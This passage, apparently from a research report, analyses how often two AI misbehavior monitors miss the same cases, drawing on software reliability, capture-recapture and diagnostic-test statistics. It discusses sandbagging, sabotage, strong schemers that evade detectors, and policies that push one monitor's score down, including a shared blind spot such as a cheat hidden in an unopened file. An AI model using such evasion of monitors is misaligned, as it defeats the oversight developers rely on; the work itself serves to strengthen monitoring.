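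For some misbehavior, *t(x)* may be close to 1 for every detector that reads a single transcript. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, studies properties that only a comparison of two runs can reveal. One is sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Another is whether one customer's private data influenced the answer given to a different customer. Xu proves a limit on balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate on bad cases and the pass rate on good ones:

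$$\text{balanced accuracy}\le \tfrac12+\tfrac12\,TV$$

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the transcripts of bad runs differ statistically from those of good runs. At a TV of 0 they do not differ, so a detector that raises false alarms on 1% of the good runs also catches only 1% of the bad ones. With two such detectors, at least 98% of the bad runs would get past both, however differently the detectors work.

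Xu also found that language-model detectors fall well short of this limit. At a TV of 1, nine language-model detectors averaged 60.9% accuracy, while a 20-line program scored 100%. When detectors were asked to imagine a second run, their accuracy was at chance (50.4%). It rose to 90.0% when they were given a real second run and the same rule for comparing the two. For this kind of misbehavior, detector B should add more if it sees a second run than if it sees only the same transcript as detector A.

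### Building the second detector differently

Eckhardt and Lee's formula uses one *t* for both detectors because it assumes that both come from the same process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave each method of development its own difficulty function. The joint miss rate then becomes

$$P(\text{both miss})=E[t_A]\,E[t_B]+\mathrm{Cov}(t_A,t_B)$$

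The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, and the pair then shares fewer misses than would be expected if their misses were independent.

Suppose that A and B each find 250 of the 1,000 cases hard and miss 40% of those and no others, and that their misses are independent within the hard cases they share. If they find the same 250 cases hard, they share 40 misses. If their hard cases overlap only by chance, in about 62 cases, they share about 10 misses and their errors are independent overall. If their hard cases do not overlap, they share no misses, and phi is −0.11. So B can miss some of the cases A finds hard without their errors being positively correlated, as long as B's hard cases are mostly different from A's.

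Negative covariance is hard to find in practice. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of experimental data. It was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative in data from an experiment that planted errors in programs. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative value in a real application. A different method can still help when the covariance is positive, as long as it is smaller than the variance it replaces. For example, Gottschalk and colleagues gave networks different two-dimensional views of the same three-dimensional digits, which reduced the correlation more efficiently than separate training had, although not enough to approach independence.

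Pairing detectors made by different methods can raise the joint miss rate if the second method is worse. Suppose A misses 10% of cases, and B, made by a new method, misses half of all cases independently of A. The pair then has a joint miss rate of 5%, compared with 4% for two detectors made by the old method.

Improving two detectors on the same examples can also make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) models two programs whose developers fix every fault that a set of tests reveals. Using the same tests for both programs, rather than choosing tests separately for each, raises the chance that both still fail on a given input. The increase equals the variance, across possible test sets, of the chance that a program still fails on that input.

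Suppose half of all possible tuning sets contain an example that teaches any detector to recognize a certain trick, and no detector recognizes the trick without it. Each detector then has a 50% chance of missing the trick. Both miss it 25% of the time if the developer draws a separate tuning set for each, but 50% of the time if they use the same set.

Popov and Littlewood conclude that when tests are hard to create but easy to run, using all of them on both programs may be better than using separate tests, because the gain in each program's reliability can outweigh the lost diversity. Labeled misbehavior is often hard to obtain, so a developer may reasonably tune both detectors on all of it, but then needs fresh cases to measure how often both miss the same misbehavior.

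### Cases that neither detector flagged

In everyday use, developers mostly learn of misbehavior because something flagged it. If reviewers read only transcripts that A or B flagged, they would find 960 of the 1,000 cases in the worked table, but not the 40 that both missed. Each detector would seem to miss about 6% instead of 10%. The joint miss rate would be zero and phi would be −0.07, so the detectors would appear to complement each other. Any pair, even two copies of one detector, would have a joint miss rate of zero on cases collected this way.

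Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many items a search has missed. Biologists use it to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If most of the second catch is marked, the population is probably not much larger than the first catch.

Suppose A flags 60 cases that reviewers confirm as misbehavior, B flags 50, and 40 of these are the same. B therefore missed 20 known cases and A missed 10. The unknown is *a*, the number both missed. Rearranging the formula for the odds ratio (OR) gives

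$$a=\mathrm{OR}\times\frac{10\times20}{40}=5\times\mathrm{OR}$$

If the detectors are independent, the odds ratio is 1 and they both missed 5 cases. If it is 9.3, as in the worked table, they both missed 47:

| Assumed odds ratio | Missed by both | Total cases | A's miss rate | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 75 | 20% | 7% |
| 3 | 15 | 85 | 29% | 18% |
| 9.3 | 47 | 117 | 49% | 40% |

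All three rows fit the 70 confirmed cases exactly. The developer has three counts (40, 20 and 10) and four unknowns: the total, the two miss rates and the odds ratio. More cases of the same sort would make the counts more precise but would not help the developer choose between the rows.

*Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) deals with the same problem in counting killings by American police. The Bureau of Justice Statistics had compared two lists covering eight years and found 1,939 killings on only the first, 1,704 on only the second, and 1,681 on both. Assuming the lists were independent, the bureau estimated that another 2,103 killings were on neither. But a killing that drew press attention was probably more likely to reach both lists, so Lum and Ball borrowed odds ratios from records of killings in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra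 Leone and Syria, where they had at least three lists. This correction raised the estimated total from 7,427 to about 10,000, with nearly half of the killings on neither list.

A developer could similarly measure the odds ratio on planted misbehavior and apply it to misbehavior in use. Lum and Ball had some reason to trust this step because the dependence between lists was surprisingly similar across the five countries. The odds ratio between detectors may vary more. In the earlier example, changing only the share of hard cases moved it from 3.8 to 54, which would change the estimate of hidden cases from 19 to 269. Unless several kinds of planted misbehavior give similar odds ratios, it would be better to report the whole range.

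With a third detector, the developer can estimate the dependence within each pair, provided they assume no further dependence among all three at once. This leaves seven unknowns to estimate from seven counts of confirmed cases. No one can test the assumption without knowing how many cases all three detectors missed. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, argue that every capture-recapture estimate rests on some untestable assumption of this kind. If researchers cannot find a suitable one for their data, they should not produce an estimate.

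A direct way to find cases that both detectors missed is to review a random sample of the transcripts that neither flagged. This requires no assumptions about how the detectors' errors depend on each other, but it can take a lot of work. If 47 cases are hidden among a million unflagged transcripts, a reviewer has to read about 21,000 on average to find one. The reviewer will also recognize a case only if a person can see the misbehavior that both detectors missed.

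### Estimating error rates without trusted labels

Capture-recapture still needs reviewers to confirm the flags. Medical researchers often can't confirm a diagnosis, because no available test shows for certain who has the disease. Latent-class models address this by treating the true condition as unobserved and inferring it from how several imperfect tests agree and disagree.

The simplest model, applied to detectors, has one unknown for the share of transcripts that contain misbehavior and two for each detector, its miss rate and its false-alarm rate. It assumes that the detectors' errors are independent among transcripts with misbehavior and among those without. Two detectors produce four patterns of verdicts, whose shares must add up to 100%, so the data provide three separate numbers for five unknowns. Three detectors provide seven numbers for seven unknowns. Four detectors provide 15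 numbers for nine unknowns, and the surplus allows a partial test of the independence assumption.

A developer therefore cannot estimate the dependence between two detectors from their results alone. Those results don't provide enough information to estimate the detectors' error rates even if the developer assumes independence, and allowing for dependence adds more unknowns. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) describes this difficulty for veterinary tests, where the data can be too few to give a unique answer once the model includes dependence.

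The Hui-Walter method makes up for the shortage of numbers from two tests by using two populations with different rates of disease. This gives six numbers for six unknowns, but only if each test has the same error rates in both populations and the tests are independent given the disease. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of sheep and goats, did not assume independence between two of its tests because both measured the same biological process. A developer could treat coding tasks and customer-service tasks as two populations, but would have to assume misbehavior is equally hard to detect in both.

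Medical tests can also be dependent because severe disease is easier to detect than mild disease, as *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes. This is the difficulty problem again, and it can seriously mislead the model. Take three detectors that each miss 40% of the hard quarter of cases, independently, and nothing else. Suppose 1,000 bad transcripts are mixed with 9,000 good ones, and there are no false alarms. All three detectors flag 804 transcripts, each pair alone flags 36, each detector alone flags 24, and the remaining 9,016 have no flags. The latent-class model fits these counts exactly, but with the wrong answers:

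| | Truth | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts | 1,000 | 917 |
| Each detector's miss rate | 10% | 4.3% |
| Each detector's false-alarm rate | 0% | 0.25% |
| Cases that A and B both miss | 40 | 2 |

The model treats most of the hard cases that only one detector caught as false alarms. It therefore overestimates the detectors' performance and estimates that they have almost no joint misses. Because the model fits the counts perfectly, the developer can't detect this error from them.

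Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, propose a weaker assumption for researchers who label texts with language models. At least three sets of labels must be independent, but only among texts with similar observed features, which can include estimated difficulty and embeddings (numerical representations of the text). They also suggest using different model families and varied prompts, and testing the assumption with four or more sets of labels. The weaker assumption would solve the problem in the example if the developer could tell which 250 cases were hard. But if a lie looks exactly like an honest answer, the text may contain no feature that shows the case is hard.

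### Where labeled cases come from

Two detectors can't supply the missing information themselves, so a developer needs cases known to be misbehavior for some other reason. Researchers can plant such cases by writing a transcript themselves, or by instructing a model to hide a flaw in code and then removing the instruction before running the detectors on the transcript. They know the label because they arranged the misbehavior, and they can produce as many cases as they want. But a model following such an instruction may openly discuss its secret task, which makes the case unrealistically easy to detect. Deleting that discussion may leave an unnatural gap. The activations a probe reads may also differ from those of a model that chose to misbehave without being told to.

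A model trained to misbehave doesn't need an instruction to do so. It writes its own transcripts, so the activations and reasoning text come from the same process as the behavior. One trained model may have learned only one or two tricks, though, so it is better to train several. Researchers can also search for cases that detector A misses. Testing detector B on these cases measures how well it performs when A is under attack, but not how often both detectors miss ordinary misbehavior.

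Failures caught in real use are the most realistic test cases, but they leave out the failures nobody noticed. They also tend to repeat tricks that developers already know, and those tricks then become examples in prompts and training data. A detector's miss rate on these cases may therefore predict poorly how often it will miss new tricks.

For Kezendirane's two detectors, adding one new kind of case reverses the sign of phi. It is 0.47 on the known attempts, but −0.38 if we add the 25 padding episodes that only Llama flagged and count those flags as correct. Because phi depends on the mix of cases, it makes more sense to report it separately for each kind of misbehavior. The benchmark *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), for example, covers three kinds: safety and permission violations, sycophancy and bias, and specification gaming (meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose). A single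 phi for all three would partly reflect differences in difficulty between the categories.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, built a benchmark called MOOD to imitate failures that nobody anticipated. Commercial detectors have already learned from huge safety datasets, so it is difficult to find a failure that is new to them. Feng and colleagues instead trained their own detectors on a restricted set of about 85,000 conversations labeled safe or unsafe, from which they left out several known kinds of failure. They then tested the detectors on seven of the missing kinds:

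- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training
- false claims that a software tool exists or has worked
- hidden use of tools, such as secretly sending data to a third party
- insecure code
- scheming by a model that has noticed it may be under test
- extreme flattery
- attempts to control the user

For instance, every call to a software tool succeeds in the training conversations, but in one test set the assistant claims that a failed call worked. To check that the withheld behaviors were absent from the training data, Feng and colleagues had a language model search samples of it for each one. The model usually flagged less than 1% of conversations, and most of those were false positives.

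At a low false-alarm rate, the ordinary detectors caught 39% of the withheld failures on average. Adding detectors of unfamiliar text raised this to 45%, a bigger gain than came from making the ordinary detector 20 times larger. One of these added detectors measures how surprising a conversation is to a language model, and another measures how far the activations it produces are from those seen in training. They measure how unusual a conversation is rather than how harmful, so they are a deliberately different method in Littlewood and Miller's sense.

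A developer could use this design to check a pair of detectors by withholding the same kinds of failure from the training of both A and B and counting joint misses only on those kinds. The failures may still not be entirely new to the detectors, because the underlying language models may have read about them in their general training data, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. The test also covers only kinds of failure that someone already knew about.

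### When the label itself is in doubt

All of these methods assume that someone can tell which cases are misbehavior. This is fairly simple if an agent deletes a file it was told to keep, but much harder if the developer wants to separate intentional misbehavior from mistakes.

Suppose an agent writes a test for dangerous capabilities that contains a bug, so every model passes. If the agent wrote in its reasoning that it didn't want the test to work, most people would call this sabotage, but without that text, the same code could be an honest error. Two agents can produce identical transcripts when one is sabotaging the work and the other can do no better, so the label depends on facts about the agent that are not in the transcript. Xu's point about sandbagging applies to the people who label transcripts as well as to detectors. Labelers may need a second run, perhaps with different incentives,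 to distinguish sabotage from inability.

The category's clear examples are usually easy to detect, though some researchers think they are enough to keep the category useful. One clear example is an agent that rewrites its own scoring code while acknowledging that this breaks the rules. If labelers discard 100 of the 250 hard cases in the worked table as ambiguous, regardless of how the detectors handled them, the expected joint miss rate falls from 4% to 2.7%, while phi rises slightly, from 0.33 to 0.36. The detectors seem to miss fewer cases together only because the labelers removed cases they could not judge.

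Using a language model as the labeler adds another source of dependence. If it overlooks the same kinds of misbehavior as A and B, it labels their joint misses as good behavior, and those cases are left out of the table. Checking that two such labelers agree does little to prevent this. Two frontier models approved an earlier version of Xu's benchmark, but a simple statistical test then revealed a bias that invalidated three of the findings.

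Developers can avoid much of the dispute about intent by labeling what the agent did instead of why. In a sandbox, they can check whether a password left the machine or whether the agent changed a test, then count how many of those events both detectors missed. The count will include accidents and leave out sabotage that has not yet had an effect the sandbox can record.

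## How often the second detector catches what the first misses

A developer who trains against A and keeps B for checking depends on B in the cases that get past A. In the worked table A misses 100 cases, and B catches 60 of them. That share is the conditional detection probability:

$$P(B\text{ catches}\mid A\text{ misses})=\frac{b}{a+b}=\frac{60}{100}=60\%$$

B catches 90% of all 1,000 cases, and 93% of the 900 that A catches. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same pattern in medicine. When two tests are positively dependent, the second is more sensitive among patients who tested positive on the first and less sensitive among those who tested negative. A developer who saves money by running B only on transcripts that A has flagged will therefore measure 93%, which overstates how well B works as a backup for the cases A misses.

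The probability also follows from the two miss rates and phi:

$$P(B\text{ catches}\mid A\text{ misses})=(1-p_B)-\phi\sqrt{\frac{p_B(1-p_B)(1-p_A)}{p_A}}$$

A medical example shows how much phi matters. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence*, considered repeating a stool test for bowel cancer. The first test caught nine of ten cancers, so its estimated miss rate is 10%, the same as for the two detectors. They calculated what share of cancers two such tests would catch between them at several assumed correlations. The last column follows from their figures:

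| Assumed phi | Caught by either test | First test's misses caught by the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 96.8% | 67.5% |
| 0.50 | 94.5% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 92.2% | 22.5% |

The combined catch rate looks reasonably high in every row because the first test accounts for most of it, but the amount the second test adds falls by three quarters.

### Direction and sample size

Unlike phi or the odds ratio, the conditional detection probability changes when the detectors swap roles. In the nested example, where A misses 100 cases and B misses 20 of the same 100, B catches 80% of A's misses and A catches none of B's. Kezendirane's pair shows the same pattern on the 14 known attempts, where Gemini caught 5 of Llama's 10 misses and Llama caught none of Gemini's 5. When the 25 padding episodes are added, Gemini still catches 5 of Llama's 10 misses, but Llama catches 25 of Gemini's 30.

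A developer deciding which detector to hold back should calculate how often each one catches what the other misses. In the nested example, these rates favor holding back the better detector. But that means training against the weaker one, and in the FAR experiments policies learned to evade weak detectors.

The estimate is also less precise than one based on all 1,000 cases would be, because it uses only the cases A missed. If B catches 60 of A's 100 misses, the 95% interval by the Wilson method (a standard approximation for proportions) runs from 50% to 69%. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points on either side takes roughly 370 misses. To find that many, the developer needs about 3,700 known cases of misbehavior if A misses 10% of them, or 37,000 if A misses 1%. Most of the work is in obtaining and labeling these cases, since B only has to score the ones A missed.

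Fanshawe and colleagues had real data on the repeated stool test from 1,309 patients, but only one of those patients could be used to estimate the conditional detection probability. Ten patients had cancer. The first test missed one of them, and the second test missed the same one. The estimate is therefore 0%, with an exact 95% interval from 0% to 97.5%.

Raising A's threshold until it misses half of all cases would provide more misses to test B on, but would overstate how often B catches the cases A misses at its original threshold. If the scores follow the normal model fitted to the worked table (ρ = 0.61), B catches about 82% of the cases in the lower half of A's scores, compared with 60% of those in the lowest tenth.

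### Discarding what A catches

The 60% figure applies when selection only discards models. Suppose a developer trains many models, discards each one that A flags, and leaves the others unchanged. The remaining misaligned models are the ones A missed, and B catches 60% of them.

This extends MacDermott's example, in which 90% of models are misaligned and one test is right 90% of the time, to two detectors. Treat each model as one case, let both detectors have the miss rates in the worked table, and let each raise a false alarm on 10% of aligned models, independently of the other. For 1,000 models:

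| | Trained | Pass A | Pass A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 100 | 90 | 81 |
| Misaligned | 900 | 90 | 36 |
| Share aligned | 10% | 50% | 69% |

If the detectors' misses were independent, only 9 misaligned models would pass both, and 90% of the passing models would be aligned. A pass from B multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by 9 (0.9/0.1) if the model is untested, but by only 2.25 (0.9/0.4) if it has already passed A.

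Dependence between false alarms matters much less here. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives the general formula for two negative results, with one covariance for the diseased group and another for the healthy group. In terms of models, where π is the share that are misaligned and $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the false-alarm rates, it becomes

$$P(\text{pass both})=\pi\,(p_Ap_B+c_1)+(1-\pi)\big((1-f_A)(1-f_B)+c_0\big)$$

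The worked table uses $c_1=0.03$ and independent false alarms. If $c_0$ is also 0.03, so that false alarms overlap as much as misses do, 84 aligned models pass instead of 81, and the aligned share of passing models rises from 69% to 70%. If $c_1$ is instead at its maximum of 0.09, B misses everything A misses. With false alarms still independent, the aligned share is 47%, slightly worse than with A alone, because B removes only aligned models from those A passed.

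Using both detectors takes more training runs. Only 117 of 1,000 models pass both, so the developer needs between eight and nine attempts on average to get one. Measuring how often B catches what A misses also takes many models, because each model is only one case. A hundred transcripts from a single misaligned model are weak evidence of how B will do on the next model. An estimate as precise as the one above would need about a hundred separately trained misaligned models that A had missed, and few developers could produce that many.

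The calculation holds if the developer retrains from scratch whenever A flags a model, but not if they keep training that model until A stops flagging it.

### Weak and strong schemers

*When should we train against a scheming monitor*, a post on the Alignment Forum, is about what training adds to the same filter. It divides the models a training process might produce into three types. Aligned models behave as intended. Weak schemers are misaligned and deceptive in ways the detector catches at least some of the time, and strong schemers are deceptive in ways that evade it. The developer must either train on the incriminating examples or leave them out, and cannot redesign the training process.

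If training removed the weak schemers and did nothing else, the other two types would keep their relative proportions:

$$P(\text{strong}\mid\text{trained})=\frac{P(\text{strong})}{P(\text{aligned})+P(\text{strong})}$$

If 30% of models are aligned, 60% are weak schemers and 10% are strong schemers, training against the detector would raise the aligned share to 75% and the strong schemer share to 25%. The post treats strong schemers as the main danger, so under its assumptions a developer should almost never train against the detector.

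Training might do better than a filter, by teaching the model not to deceive anyone. The post measures this with a coefficient R. Let Q be the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers. R is Q after training divided by Q without it, so R is 1 for a pure filter, above 1 if training favors aligned models, and below 1 if it favors undetectable scheming. After training, the share of strong schemers is 1/(1 + Q), where Q is R × P(aligned)/P(strong). Requiring that share to be no larger than P(strong) gives

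$$R\ge 1+\frac{P(\text{weak})}{P(\text{aligned})}$$

In the post's example, a developer runs the detector on several checkpoints (saved versions of the model from similar training runs) and finds that about 60% are weak schemers. The developer thinks strong scheming is less than 10% likely at this level of capability, which leaves at least 30% aligned. R must then be at least 1 + 0.6/0.3 = 3. The post recommends against training here because there is little evidence that R is that high.

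The condition implies that the more often the detector fires, the stronger the case against training on what it finds. The post accepts this odd consequence. If only 30% of checkpoints were weak schemers and 60% were aligned, an R of 1.5 would be enough. More examples give a fuller picture of the unwanted behavior, but also of which failures are detectable. The post allows exceptions. For example, a developer about to hand over critical work to AI might accept more strong schemers in exchange for more aligned models, since even a weak schemer could be catastrophic in that position.

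A footnote suggests estimating R by building several detectors that seem uncorrelated, training against some and evaluating with the others. A commenter doubted that anyone could currently find enough uncorrelated detectors, and expected companies to be tempted to declare success once the most obvious warning sign disappeared. Another reply defended training on the flagged examples for common, individually minor failures such as sandbagging, because seeing the same failure again is of little use.

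According to the footnote, the result might not carry over to situations nobody measured. A numerical example shows a more immediate problem. Suppose the true value of R is 1, and B catches 60% of strong schemers and raises no false alarms. Before training, A passes 40 of every 100 checkpoints, 30 aligned and 10 strong schemers. B flags 6, so the developer counts 34 good models and 6 bad ones, a ratio of 5.7 to 1. After training, 75 of every 100 models are aligned and 25 are strong schemers. If B still catches 60% of the schemers, it flags 15, so the ratio is again 5.7 to 1 and the estimate of R is correctly 1.

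But if training has reduced B's catch rate to 20%, B flags only 5. The ratio becomes 19 to 1 and the estimate of R is 3.4, which clears the threshold of 3 even though the share of strong schemers has risen from 10% to 25%. The results look the same whether B has stopped working or training has generalized well, so anyone using B to estimate R must first establish that it still works after training.

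### From verdicts to scores

The conditional detection probability averages over all of A's misses, including cases that A nearly caught and cases it scored as perfectly innocent. Optimization pressure favors the second kind. A developer who has the scores can sort the misbehavior cases by A's score, divide them into bins, and plot the share that B catches in each. Under the normal model for the worked table, the curve would be:

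| A's score, relative to its mean on misbehavior | B's catch rate |
|---|---|
| At the mean | 95% |
| 1 standard deviation below | 80% |
| 1.28 below (A's threshold) | 74% |
| 2 below | 53% |
| 3 below | 24% |

This averages 60% over everything below A's threshold. A flat curve can give the same average. In the earlier example with 250 hard cases, the detectors are independent among those cases, so B catches 60% of A's misses no matter how low A scored them. Both explanations fit the worked table equally well, but they imply very different catch rates for B against a policy that pushes A's score as low as it can.

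The left end of the plot is the part that matters, but it has the least data. In the worked table, the lowest tenth of A's misses is ten cases. If B caught four of them, the Wilson interval would run from 17% to 69%, which is compatible with both curves.

Evidence that two detectors complement each other often comes from cases where the first detector is uncertain. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes a system where a low-compute probe checks every conversation and sends those it is least certain about to a language model. The combination outperformed either component alone, even when the language model was weaker than the probe. That is good evidence that the two make different errors on borderline cases. But the language model did not check conversations the probe had confidently cleared, so the result does not measure how often it would catch the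 probe's confident misses.

### Picking the lowest score of 100

The mildest realistic form of optimization pressure is best-of-*n* selection: the policy writes *n* answers, and the developer, or the policy itself, keeps the one that A finds least suspicious. Suppose all *n* answers contain misbehavior. (If some were honest, A's lowest score would often belong to an honest one, and the selection would have done some good.)

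Rescale both scores so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among the misbehaving answers. If they follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation *r*, B's score is a multiple of A's plus independent noise:

$$S_B=r\,S_A+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\varepsilon$$

The selection looks only at $S_A$, so the noise ε still averages zero in the chosen answer. On average the lowest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. Hence

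$$E[S_B\mid\text{lowest }S_A\text{ of }100]=-2.5\,r$$

A's score falls by 2.5 standard deviations and B's by 2.5*r*. The drop grows slowly with the number of samples. A's score falls by 1.5 standard deviations with 10 samples, 3.2 with 1,000 and 3.9 with 10,000.

Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, gives realistic values for *r*. He had 24 open-weight language models score Python programs, 172 of which contained a deliberate backdoor, and correlated the scores of each pair of models on those 172 alone. The correlation averaged about 0.18 among weak detectors and 0.58 among competent ones from different model families. If B originally catches 90% of misbehavior, the effect of picking the lowest of 100 is:

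| *r* | Fall in B's score | B's catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 0.18 | 0.45 | 80% |
| 0.58 | 1.45 | 42% |
| 0.61 (worked table) | 1.5 | 38% |
| 1 | 2.5 | about 0% |

In the row for the worked table, B's catch rate depends heavily on how the policy selects answers. If the policy stopped at the first answer that A missed, B would catch 60%, which is the conditional detection probability. If it kept the lowest-scoring of 100 answers, B would catch 38%, with the same detectors and the same supply of answers.

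Choosing a pair with a low *r* can mean choosing weak detectors. Jha separated the agreement between two detectors into a part due to some backdoors being easier for all detectors to catch and a part due to shared error. Better detectors agreed more, and the increase came from the first part. Weak detectors had a low correlation largely because they made different errors, and a detector that weak would not start with a 90% catch rate. Choosing B from another model family may not help much either. Pairs from the same family had correlations only 0.064 higher than pairs from different families, a gap that chance could explain (p = 0.18). Even if the gap is real, it would change the fall in B's score by only 0.16 standard deviations.

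Jha's values may not fit the formula, where *r* is the correlation among misbehaving answers to the same task. His programs solved many different problems, and some of the correlation may arise because backdoors are easier to hide in solutions to some problems than to others. A policy picking among 100 answers to one problem can't choose the problem. The correlation within a task could be lower or higher than the correlation across tasks. A developer can measure it by sampling many misbehaving answers per task and correlating the two detectors' scores within each task.

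The developer also can't measure *r* on A's lowest scores alone, because the correlation is weaker there. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) proved that if a goal and a measure of it are both normally distributed, optimizing the measure usually keeps raising the goal in proportion, while the correlation between them within the selected cases shrinks toward zero. For two detectors with an *r* of 0.61, the correlation is 0.30 within the lowest tenth of A's scores and 0.23 within the lowest hundredth. B's average score in that lowest hundredth is still 1.6 standard deviations below its mean, so the weaker correlation doesn't show that the detectors stop agreeing at the extremes.

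### Where the rule fails

The 2.5*r* rule needs B's average score to change in a straight line with A's. Without that, a correlation guarantees very little. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, proved a lower bound on how much a true reward improves when a policy optimizes a correlated substitute. Applying their argument to two detectors, and then again with the sign of B's score reversed, gives a bound on both sides:

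$$|\Delta_B-r\,\Delta_A|\;\le\;\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\Delta_A^2}$$

Here $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ are the changes in the average scores, in standard deviations, and χ² measures how far the distribution of selected answers differs from the original. For the lowest of 100, χ² is about 49. With an *r* of 0.61, B's average score could fall by as much as 6.7 standard deviations or rise by as much as 3.7 under the bound. A sufficiently curved relation between the scores could reach either extreme. Real detectors are unlikely to have such a relation, but ruling it out requires a plot of B's scores against A's, since *r* alone is not enough.

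Dependence confined to the tail is a more plausible problem. Suppose two detectors are independent on 99% of misbehaving answers. The remaining 1% put the cheat in a file that neither detector opens, and both score those answers 4 standard deviations below the ordinary mean. Their overall correlation is just 0.14. The table compares this pair with the normal pair by the share of A's misses that B also misses:

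| Each detector misses | Normal pair, *r* = 0.61 | Pair with a shared blind spot | Independent pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 51% | 50% |
| 10% | 40% | 18% | 10% |
| 1% | 20% | nearly 100% | 1% |

At the 10% threshold, the pair with the blind spot has a conditional detection probability of 82%, against 60% for the other pair. But a batch of 100 answers has a 63% chance of containing at least one that uses the unopened file, and when it does, such an answer almost always gets A's lowest score. B therefore catches about a third of the selected answers, while the 2.5*r* rule predicts 83%. With 1,000 answers per batch, B catches almost none.

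Statisticians call the limit of this share, as the thresholds become stricter, the tail dependence. A joint normal model can't detect it, because the model sets it to zero whenever *r* is below 1. Estimating it directly takes a lot of data, since the lowest 1% of A's scores among 1,000 cases is only ten cases. A developer should at least read those ten to see whether they have something in common.

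The tail can also help the developer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) argue in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is extremely large. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case with such a gap in which pushing the measure up drives the goal down to its minimum. That is bad for someone who wants the goal, but it would be good for a developer holding back a second detector, because the "goal" is then B's verdict of innocence. If A's lowest scores come from a rare phrase that causes errors only in A, a policy that finds the phrase leaves B's catch rate unchanged or even raises it.

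All of this concerns choosing among answers the policy already gives. *r* and the plot contain no information about behavior missing from the sample, and Liu and colleagues' bound does not apply to it. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained policies in five simulated settings on a reward that correlated with the true one under ordinary behavior. In each setting, the correlation broke down and the true reward dropped. In a traffic simulation that used average speed as a proxy for short commutes, the trained cars blocked the highway on-ramps so that traffic already on the highway could move freely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so no one could have predicted it from a correlation measured on human driving.

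## Disagreement on cases found by searching against one detector

Before training anything, a developer can search for misbehavior that A scores as innocent and count how many of those cases B catches. This search can find cases that the original sample lacks.

### The procedure

1. Fix both thresholds and decide what counts as misbehavior.
2. Search for misbehavior that A scores below its threshold. The searcher can be a person, a program that samples many answers and keeps the least suspicious, or a model that learns from A's scores.
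3. Keep B out of the search. B's scores must not affect which cases the searcher keeps or when the search stops.
4. Confirm that each case is misbehavior, using evidence that comes from neither detector.
5. Score the confirmed cases with B, and compare its catch rate with its rate on A's ordinary misses.

In the worked table, B catches 60% of A's ordinary misses. If it catches 40% of the cases found by search, the 20-point drop is the effect of the search. A gap near zero suggests that the search only found more of A's usual misses. If B catches 85%, the search has probably exploited a quirk of A that B doesn't share. The normal model fitted to the table predicts that B will catch 38% when the policy keeps the lowest-scoring of 100 answers. A result of 40% from that kind of search would therefore fit the model, but 10% would point to a shared blind spot that the correlation doesn't capture.

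The comparison is fair only if both sets of cases come from the same policy and the same mix of tasks. If the search drifts toward harder tasks, B's catch rate will fall regardless of A's scores. One control is to run the same searcher without showing it A's scores, and to use the cases A misses in that run as the ordinary misses. The gap between B's two catch rates is also noisier than either rate. If B catches 60 of 100 ordinary misses and 45 of 100 cases found by searching against A, the 95% interval for the 15-point gap runs from about 1 to 29 points.

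*Helping or Herding?* (2023) describes an early experiment of this kind with reward models, which are trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer. One reward model picked the best of several answers, and others then scored the answer it picked. Reward models that shared the first one's pretraining also overrated that answer, while those pretrained separately gave it significantly lower scores. Jha found no clear benefit on ordinary backdoors from choosing detectors of different families. Searching against one detector may reveal a difference that doesn't show up on ordinary cases, although rating answers and finding backdoors are different tasks.

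### Confirming that the cases are misbehavior

A search for misbehavior that A misses finds honest answers most easily, because A correctly scores them as innocent. Suppose the 1,000 misbehavior cases in the worked table are mixed with 9,000 honest answers, A raises false alarms on 1% of the honest answers, and a labeler wrongly calls 1% of them misbehavior. The search then returns A's 100 real misses plus about 89 mislabeled honest answers. B catches 60 of the real misses and correctly passes nearly all the honest answers, so its measured catch rate is about 32%. If the ordinary misses were planted cases with certain labels, B's catch rate on them would be 60%, and labeling errors alone would account for the 28-point gap.

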